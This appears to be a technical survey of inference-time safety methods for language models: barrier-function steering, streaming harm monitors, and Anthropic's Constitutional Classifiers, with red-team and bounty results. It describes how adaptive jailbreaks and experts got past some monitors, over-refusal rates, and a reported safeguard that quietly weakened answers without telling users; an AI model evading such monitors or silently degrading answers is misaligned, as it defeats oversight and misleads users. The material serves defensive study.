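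CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue published in 2024, applied this idea to scores of the text itself. Text grows one token at a time, so the condition limits how far the score may fall at each step. If $b(x)$ is the score of prefix $x$ and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, token $y$ is allowed only if $b(xy)\ge(1-\alpha)\,b(x)$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the prefix scores 0.4, the next token may not lower the score below 0.2.

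Scoring text at every step can be slow. Tran and colleagues point out that steering with a barrier on the text requires solving an optimisation problem during generation. Their method, BarrierSteer, works on hidden states instead.

### Learning the barriers

BarrierSteer replaces SaP's facets with small neural networks, four by default, which can learn curved boundaries. Each network $b_k$ takes a hidden state and outputs one number, and a state counts as safe if none of the outputs is negative. Training minimises

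$$\sum_{h\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{k}\big[-b_k(h)\big]_+\ +\ \lambda\sum_{h\ \text{unsafe}}\Big[\min_k b_k(h)+\varepsilon\Big]_+,$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum over safe states adds a penalty for every barrier that wrongly rejects one. The sum over unsafe states adds a penalty unless at least one barrier falls to $-\varepsilon$ or lower, and $\lambda$ sets how much these penalties count. Suppose there are two barriers with outputs 0.5 and −0.3, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A safe state would add 0.3 to the loss, and an unsafe state would add nothing.

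The labels come from finished answers, as in FUDGE. If a classifier judges an answer harmful, the hidden states at all its tokens count as unsafe, even at a harmless opening such as "Here is an overview". The barriers can then learn early signs that an answer will turn harmful, but only for the kinds of prompt in the training data. Because every token gets a label, 320 harmful requests yielded about 2.75 million labelled states for Gemma.

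### Correcting one step

For each token, BarrierSteer computes the hidden state $h_t$ at layer 20 and evaluates the barriers. If none is negative, it changes nothing. Otherwise it compares $h_t$ with the state at the previous token, $h_{t-1}$, and treats the difference as the move the model is trying to make. It then finds the closest move $u$ that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_u\ \big\|u-(h_t-h_{t-1})\big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b_k(h_t)\cdot u+\alpha\, b_k(h_t)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k.$$

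This is a standard quadratic program that minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Here $\nabla b_k$ is the gradient of $b_k$. Generation continues from the corrected state, $h_{t-1}+u$.

For example, suppose the only barrier, $b(h)$, is the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The previous state was (0.2, 0), and the model's proposed next state is (−0.3, 0.4).

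1. The barrier at the proposed state is −0.3, so the state needs correcting.
2. The proposed move is (−0.5, 0.4).
3. The gradient is (1, 0), so the condition is $u_1+0.5\times(-0.3)\ge 0$, or $u_1\ge 0.15$.
4. The closest move that satisfies it is (0.15, 0.4).
5. Adding this move to the previous state gives the corrected state, (0.35, 0.4).

The second coordinate stays as the model proposed because it doesn't affect the barrier. With $\alpha=0.01$, the corrected state would be (0.203, 0.4). If the boundary is flat and the previous state was safe, even a tiny $\alpha$ keeps the corrected state from crossing it.

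If the previous state was already unsafe, one correction step can leave the new state outside the safe set, as Tran and colleagues confirm. For example, starting from (−0.4, 0) with the same proposal and $\alpha=0.5$, the corrected state is (−0.25, 0.4), which is still outside.

With a single barrier, the program can calculate the answer directly. Writing $u_0$ for the proposed move, it is

$$u=u_0+\left[\frac{-\alpha\, b(h_t)-\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u_0}{\|\nabla b(h_t)\|^2}\right]_+\nabla b(h_t).$$

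This makes the method much faster than SaP. Each correction took 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP's 100 adjustments. Answering a set of test prompts took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer, and 102 with SaP.

### Merging several constraints

To use the direct formula with several barriers, BarrierSteer first merges them into one:

$$B(h)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}.$$

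$B$ is a smooth approximation of the smallest barrier value and never exceeds it, so if $B$ is at least zero, every barrier value is too. But $B$ can be negative even when every barrier value is positive. With barrier values of 0.1 and 0.2, $B$ is 0.07 when $\kappa=10$ and −0.54 when $\kappa=1$. A large $\kappa$ concentrates the correction on the constraint closest to violation, while a small one spreads it over all of them.

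Merging lets developers train a barrier for each type of harm and combine the barriers later. Tran and colleagues did this on Qwen2-1.5B for 14 categories, including cyberattacks, fraud and private information, using prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset. Without steering, 22.8% of answers to new prompts were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average across the 14, and merging them all reduced it to 0.86%.

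They obtained the 0.86% with $\kappa=0.01$, which makes $B$ a poor approximation of the smallest barrier. If all 14 barriers have the same value, $B$ is 264 below that value. A state can therefore satisfy almost every barrier and still have a strongly negative $B$, so once one barrier triggers a correction, the correction is likely to be large. With $\kappa=50$, $B$ is much closer to the true minimum, and 7.6% of answers were harmful.

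Tran and colleagues report only the harmful rate for this experiment, so the effect on ordinary answers is unknown. It could be large, since in a separate test on Gemma with four barriers, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71% to 44%.

### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in *Barrier Steering* states that the corrected move satisfies the barrier condition for $B$, and that a hidden state inside the merged safe set therefore stays inside after the update. If the hidden state is outside, each step shrinks the violation $-B$ to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous value. This is a reduction of at least 9.5% per step at $\alpha=0.1$, and at least about 1% at $\alpha=0.01$.

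The proof treats the hidden state as a point that moves smoothly, with the chosen move $u$ as its velocity. Tran and colleagues assume this only in a small neighbourhood around each step. But a language model generates tokens in discrete steps, and its hidden state can change a great deal from one token to the next.

The correction can fail when the state makes a long jump and the boundary is curved. Suppose the state is a single number that is safe if it is at least 1 away from zero, so $b(h)=h^2-1$. The previous state is −1.1, which is safe, and the proposed state is 0.5, where $b$ is −0.75. The gradient at 0.5 is 1 and the proposed move is 1.6. With $\alpha=0.5$, the left side of the condition is 1.6 − 0.375, which is positive, so the program makes no change and the state stays unsafe. If the state had moved smoothly from −1.1, the condition would have stopped it at the boundary, −1.

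Even if the local model were exact, the theorem would apply only to the learned boundary. The barriers are learned from a finite set of labelled answers, and an unfamiliar prompt may lead to harmful text through states they classify as safe. The layers after layer 20 then process the corrected state, and the sampling program draws a token at random. Tran and colleagues say that these steps can produce unsafe text from a state the barriers classify as safe, and that the method has no worst-case guarantee for text.

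### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench to train the barriers and another 80 to test them. The prompts for both sets came from the same nine kinds of attack, so this fixed test measures whether the barriers work for new requests but not for new kinds of attack. For evaluation only, they added an attack that searched for prompts that succeeded while the defence was running.

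The table shows each rate without steering and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
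| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The fixed attacks almost never succeeded against BarrierSteer, largely because of the correction itself. When the researchers used the same barriers on Gemma to decide when to intervene but replaced the computed correction with ablation or addition, the fixed attacks succeeded 12.5% and 18.2% of the time, respectively. However, the HarmBench classifier that labelled the training answers also judged the test answers. As with InferenceGuard, the barriers may have learned to satisfy that classifier in cases where a person would still see harm.

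Under the adaptive attack, the results varied widely between models. For Gemma, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 19.5% to zero, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time. That figure may overstate the protection, because the standard deviation across runs was 23 percentage points and the rate was between 64% and 73% at the six other strengths the researchers tried. Directional ablation did better, at 32%, though it damaged the model's ability in mathematics.

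On Llama-2, BarrierSteer almost stopped the adaptive attack, but a simple reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly did nearly as well, reducing the attack's success rate to 2%. However, the reminder had an over-refusal rate of 68%, compared with 43.4% for BarrierSteer. The evidence for BarrierSteer is perhaps strongest on Ministral, where it cut the adaptive attack's success rate by almost three quarters, while SaP, ablation, addition and the reminder left it at 70% or more.

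The results also depend on the strength $\alpha$, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text gives 0.01 for all four models, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 match those that Tran and colleagues list elsewhere for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than with no defence, and 61% on Ministral.

### The price of a stronger correction

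On Qwen2-1.5B, a stronger correction stopped more adaptive attacks but made the model less useful.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Adaptive attack succeeds | Over-refusal | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
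| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.3 nearly eliminated successful adaptive attacks, but the model then refused seven in ten of the harmless test requests. Its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 43.6%. Since MMLU questions have four options, guessing would score 25%, so the drop removed about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

Math accuracy had already halved at the default strength of 0.01, and reducing the strength to 0.001 did not restore it. SaP, addition and ablation also lowered it to about 13%. Because such different methods had the same effect, the cause may be something the tests had in common rather than the strength of the correction.

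The useful range of the strength $\alpha$ can be narrow. On Ministral, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 19.6% to 11.3%, but over-refusal rose from 21% to 68% and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63% to 10%. A developer would have to tune the strength for each model, and a value chosen against one set of attacks may be too weak for another.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

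The barrier condition allows a state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so a small error can push it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that also keeps the state a minimum distance from the boundary. The paper analyses a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and treats its layers as continuous time. The controller adjusts the representation of the first token, and a toxicity classifier scores the representation of the last.

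Earlier work had used this kind of control. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a result that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights, if the controller can change one token added in front of the text. The controller can therefore nearly always influence the score as needed, whether or not the score measures harm correctly. Singh and colleagues add that the result doesn't guarantee this for a particular trained model, so a developer would have to check the condition for that model.

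Let $m$ be the clearance, meaning the toxicity limit minus the current score. The new filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as $m$ falls towards a chosen margin $\varepsilon$. One version is

$$\Phi(m)=\ln\frac{m}{m-\varepsilon},\qquad m>\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\Phi$ is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15, and 2.40 at 0.11. The filter chooses the smallest adjustment that enforces

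$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}\ \le\ -\beta\,\big(\Phi(m)-\Phi(m_c)\big),$$

where $m_c$ is a target clearance above $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ sets the speed. Whenever the clearance is below the target, $\Phi$ has to fall, so the clearance has to grow. With $\beta=2$ and a target of 0.3, a clearance of 0.15 must grow at a rate of at least 0.10 per unit of time. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance then never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

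They tested this in a simulation with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and a single attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the toxicity limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier function. No run crossed the limit with either method, but 1.3% of runs with the new filter came closer than 0.1, the margin the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues think the likely cause is that the simulation updated the controller in steps, whereas the theorem assumes it acts continuously.

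The extra distance required much larger adjustments, with a typical size of 24.2 compared with 0.43 for the ordinary barrier. It also gave some protection against an adversary who disturbed the controller's input. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the score crossed the limit in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At twice that disturbance, the rates were 65% and 78%.

Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models. Their proof also requires the clearance to start above the margin and, if it starts below the target, to already be growing fast enough. A hostile prompt can violate this requirement by putting the model close to the limit before it writes anything, and Singh and colleagues leave open how to handle such prompts.

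## Monitoring an answer as it is written and stopping it

A streaming monitor is a classifier that judges an answer while the model is still writing it. If the classifier's score crosses a threshold, the surrounding software intervenes. Unlike BarrierSteer and the other methods described so far, a monitor doesn't change which tokens the model is likely to write. Developers can add one without retraining the model, which may be why widely used products have adopted this approach.

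### What a monitor reads and when it decides

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, Qwen3Guard-Stream. The chat software sends the user's prompt to the language model and the monitor at the same time. One part of the monitor labels the prompt, and the software may then end the conversation. Otherwise, the software forwards each new token of the answer to the monitor, and another part labels the answer so far as safe, controversial or unsafe.

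Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model that reads text, so it works with any language model but needs its own computation. Other monitors are probes that read the language model's hidden states. *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes one that added 0.8% to 2.3% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters.

A monitor can check an answer at every token, at every tenth token, or at the end of each sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each sentence in a buffer until it passes the check. The model writes the next sentence while the monitor checks the current one.

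Yu and colleagues estimated the delay from checking by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Each check took 36 milliseconds and ran while the model wrote the next chunk, which took at least 62.5 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. Only the last check therefore kept the reader waiting, adding 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for each check would have added 576 milliseconds.

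A buffer prevents the reader from seeing any passage that the monitor rejected, whatever the prompt, as long as the software works as intended. Without a buffer, the reader sees everything written before the monitor flags a problem. In both cases, harmful text that the monitor accepts reaches the reader.

A monitor also cannot undo a stop. In the first section's example, if the monitor flags the quoted insult about thieves, the answer ends before the refutation.

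Stopping an answer does not produce the ideal distribution from the first section either. If 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful and the monitor catches them all, 30% of readers get a fragment or a notice. Under the ideal distribution, they would get one of the model's harmless answers. To come closer to that, the program has to try again, for example by rollback, which deletes part of the answer and regenerates it.

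### Labels for whole answers, decisions on single tokens

Training data for monitors usually consists of complete answers with one label each, but the monitor has to score prefixes. The simplest solution is to give every prefix the label of its finished answer, as FUDGE does. If two training answers both begin "Here is an overview of the process" and only one later turns harmful, the classifier will learn to score this opening 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

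For these two answers, 0.5 is the correct forecast. But harmful answers are much rarer in real traffic than in most training sets for monitors, so the same opening should get a far lower score there. Developers have tried several ways to work around this problem.

**Token labels.** Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained on labels that show where in an answer the harm begins. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call this boundary detection, because the monitor learns to find the earliest prefix that is already unsafe. They point out that the labels are expensive and depend on the procedure that sets the boundary. The labels are also tied to one tokenizer, which makes them hard to reuse for a monitor with a different vocabulary. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, add that whether a token is harmful often depends on distant context, and that any change in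 safety policy requires relabelling the data.

**Sentence labels.** Yu and colleagues cut answers at sentence boundaries and labelled each partial answer as safe, uncertain or unsafe, based on what it contained so far. For unsafe answers, they took more samples around the sentence where the harm first appeared. Training SentGuard on these partial answers as well as complete ones raised the share of unsafe answers it caught in the first sentence from 53.9% to 83.5% on WildGuardTest, a set of prompts and answers for testing safety classifiers. PGuard's developers chose a similar compromise, labelling segments of text and training the probe only on positions near the end of each segment.

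StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' monitor, predicts how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. For each prefix in the training data, four language models each write four continuations. An existing safety classifier scores the harmfulness of the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average is the training target.

This is the value function from Controlled Decoding, with harm in place of reward. But the continuations come from a fixed pool of models, and the monitored model may produce harmful text more or less often than they do after the same prefix. StreamGuard also learns the mistakes of the classifier that scored the continuations, which was another version of Qwen3Guard.

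Boundary detection and forecasting can lead to different decisions on the same prefix. If a prefix is harmless so far but three quarters of its continuations are harmful, a perfect boundary detector lets it pass. A perfect forecaster with a threshold of 0.5 stops it, including in the quarter of cases where the answer would have been harmless.

### How early the flags come

Yu and colleagues measured how much of an unsafe answer SentGuard processes before flagging it, and how many fewer tokens the model generates as a result. These two figures give a rough estimate of how many tokens SentGuard processes before the flag.

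| Test set | Share of answer read | Tokens saved | Tokens read (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.69% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.73% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.00% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.15% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.67% | 451 | 22 |

The share varies almost sixfold, mostly because the answers differ in length. On every test set, SentGuard decides after about 20 tokens, which is one or two sentences. Averaged over the five sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. On WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 4.5% for SentGuard and 4.0% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

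PGuard also flagged unsafe answers early. Of those it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text.

None of these numbers measures whether a flag came before or after the harm began. Kavumba and colleagues tested this on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
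|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard's advantage comes from missing fewer answers, since it was late about as often. The test is also a weak measure of forecasting, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers, which leaves almost no earlier text to forecast from. A flag that comes too soon also counts as on time.

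Fang and colleagues tested whether monitors intervene too early. They chose 300 answers in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate, had people mark the unsafe tokens, and compared the first marked token with the point where each monitor intervened. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, another monitor trained on token labels, tended to stop answers well before the harm began. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that these monitors react to isolated keywords instead of the context.

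Their own monitor, NExT-Guard, intervened close to the marked point. It uses no token labels. It takes a safety classifier for finished answers and splits its hidden states into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state with only a few active features. It then picks the features (typically 32) whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers, and adds up their weighted activity at each token.

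All 300 of these answers went on to contain unsafe text, so the early flags were not false alarms. A forecaster is supposed to flag such answers early. Early flags are a problem only if the monitor also stops harmless answers that begin the same way, which the timing comparison does not measure.

NExT-Guard's accuracy is also in dispute. Fang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 84.3 for judging answers, compared with 75.7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. (F1 combines the share of unsafe answers a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) PGuard's developers, who were presenting a competing system, tested both and got 63.4 for NExT-Guard and 83.0 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. They used a different set of benchmarks, ran NExT-Guard on a general-purpose model instead of a safety classifier, and had to choose its threshold themselves.

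### How false alarms add up

A monitor that decides at every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a harmless token with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the results are:

| Length of harmless answer | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0% |
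| 1,000 tokens | 9.5% |
| 10,000 tokens | 63.2% |

To stop no more than one in 2,000 harmless answers of 1,000 tokens each, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in two million tokens.

In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated because the tokens share most of their context, so false alarms tend to cluster in a few answers about sensitive subjects. With the same average error rate per token, the share of 1,000-token answers stopped wrongly could be anywhere from 0.01%, if the errors fall only in answers where every token is wrongly flagged, to 10%, if no answer contains more than one error. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole answers, because accuracy on single tokens is a poor guide to how often answers are stopped wrongly.

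One remedy, which Kavumba and colleagues take from Qwen3Guard-Stream, is to count an answer as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. If errors were independent, this would reduce wrongful stops in the example from 9.5% to 0.001%. The real reduction is smaller because errors cluster, and a misleading phrase can easily cause two flags in a row.

Another method is to average the scores over a window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on the average of its last 16 scores. Suppose ordinary tokens score −4, and the system raises a flag when the average is above zero. If a single harmless token scores 20, the average rises only to −2.5 and the system raises no flag. If the text turns harmful and each new token scores 4, the average passes zero at the ninth harmful token.

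Smoothing causes this delay of nine tokens, which the reader will see unless a buffer holds them back. Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of about 16 tokens gave the lowest attack success rate, and that much shorter or longer windows did worse. In use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which gives older scores less and less weight, so the program stores only one number between tokens instead of 16.

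A system can also run a second check before it stops an answer. In *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream monitors the answer. When it flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts how the answer will continue and reasons in writing about whether the whole answer would be harmful. The system blocks the answer only if the second model also judges it harmful.

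Wang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o as the protected model and GPT-5 as the judge. Without the second opinion, average over-refusal on four sets of harmless but sensitive requests was 28.7%, and attacks from four existing jailbreak methods succeeded 12.0% of the time. With it, over-refusal fell to 7.2%, and attack success rose only to 12.5%. Most of the flags that the second opinion overturned therefore seem to have been false alarms. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks.

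False alarms are rarer on ordinary requests but still noticeable. PGuard's variants stopped an average of 2.3 to 2.8% (about one in 40) of harmless answers drawn from general collections of instructions and real chatbot conversations.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's monitors are probably the most thoroughly tested in the published literature. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting strategies that reliably draw detailed harmful information from a model on the vast majority of questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy that works repeatedly matters more in these fields than a single leaked fact, because a person without expertise would need help with many steps.

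The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the classifiers should allow, such as high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training writes prompts and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase this material and combine it with known jailbreak techniques. If the rules change, the developers can generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

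The 2025 system has two classifiers, one that reads only the prompt and one that reads only the answer. At every token, the answer classifier predicts how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that likelihood exceeds a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues trained this classifier on whole-answer labels and tried two ways of applying them. The first compares the label with the prediction at every token. The second compares it with the highest prediction so far, because in use one high score is enough to end an answer. If the predictions for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the second method treats them as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The second method improved performance, but only the token with the highest score contributes to learning, which can make training difficult.

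To test the system, its developers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a lower bound of about 3,200. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unprotected model, and nobody got more than six at a similar level of detail.

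A monitor's protection depends on the code around it as well as on its accuracy. In one case, a software error let the system keep sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a problem, and the resulting report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

The classifiers that withstood this test were a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. They tested this version with automated attacks, including new ones, and it refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. The version with the low refusal rate did not go through the thousands of hours of human testing.

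### Reading the answer together with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found further attacks that got past the 2025 design. In some of them, the model's output looked harmless without the prompt. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the whole conversation as context each time. It needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers because it used a larger model to check the answers.

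One system reduces computation by arranging two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a large classifier, which alone can block an answer. Many false alarms from the small classifier are therefore acceptable, and it passed on about 10% of traffic.

The small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the large one. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes one unit of computation, the cascade uses about 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so reducing its computation saves the most.

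The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden states from all layers of the protected model by learned weights and sums the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

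The probe also learns from labels for whole exchanges, and its training deals with harmless openings by weighting the positions. If $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score at position $t$, the weight of that position in the training loss is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\bar z_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ was 1 in the experiments. Suppose an exchange has the label "harmful" and the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2. The weights are then about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe incurs almost no penalty for judging the opening harmless, because the position where it detected harm carries nearly all the weight. In an exchange with the label "harmless", any position with a high score gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

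When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a large classifier and takes a weighted average of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. For instance, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −5 give −0.6. The combination worked better than either part alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, perhaps because the probe uses hidden states while the classifier uses text.

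### How strong the red-team evidence is

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by paying people to try to make each one answer eight forbidden questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows what the attackers found, how much computation each system used relative to the 2025 design, and the share of real queries it refused.

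| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per thousand queries | Relative cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and clear, but the differences in robustness are less certain because attackers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, attackers would find about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that the queries are independent, which they are not, since an attacker learns from each attempt.

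The four systems also did not all guard the same model, and the conditions changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced half of the questions, and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than they appear in the table.

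Universal jailbreaks are the more important measure. These are attacks that get the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found four against the 2025 design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the programme found one against the cascade or the final system, which was attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours.

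According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what a determined expert could do. The footnote does not mention the final system, and the contest results do not show that it would have withstood the same experts.

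Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers recorded their decisions on real traffic without acting on them. They contrast this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham's group implemented the 2025 design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade did.

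A rate of 0.05% means one flag in 2,000 queries, but it doesn't measure how many of those flags were mistakes. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, and the system caught every one, 98% of its flags would still be on other queries.

### What deployed models do after a flag

The monitors in these papers stop the answer, but Anthropic's recent products respond in several ways, depending on the subject. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request, including files, search results and other material the model reads. The table shows what happens when they flag a request to Claude Opus 5 or its successor, Opus 5.5. Opus 4.8 is an older and less capable model.

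| Subject of the flag | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky cybersecurity work | May hand over to Opus 4.8 | May hand over to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No handover; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Hands over to Opus 5 |
| Some work on building advanced language models | No handover | Hands over to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |

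In a handover, the weaker model answers the same request, and the user sees a notice about the switch. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. When a flag comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the text the first model had already sent.

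Software that uses the models through Anthropic's programming interface has to handle flags itself. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, when a classifier blocks a request, the interface returns a response marked as a refusal, with a code identifying the classifier. The code distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself. Developers can set the interface to retry blocked requests automatically on a weaker model.

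Handing a flagged question over to another model makes a false alarm less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A developer can therefore use a more sensitive monitor. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It judged that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and deliberately launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. The news site Silicon Canals reported at the time that questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines were going to the weaker Opus 4.8.

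In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in its tests. This large a drop suggests that most of the earlier flags were for harmless questions. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful requests and to research with possible harmful uses, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

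A system can also respond to a flag without telling the user. Silicon Canals reported that another safeguard in Fable 5 had quietly worsened the model's answers about developing advanced AI, and that Anthropic had disclosed this only in the model's 319-page system card, the technical document released with it. Users who don't know an answer has been weakened may rely on it, whereas a visible refusal would let them rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

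## Recovering after a harmful beginning

A streaming monitor can only cut a harmful answer off, but a model sometimes corrects itself partway through, as in "First, find out when the family is away. Actually, I can't help with burglary." How often it does so depends on the success probability of a prefix that already contains harmful text. The lower that probability, the more likely it is that a few unlucky tokens early on will make the whole answer harmful.

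### How deep safety training reaches

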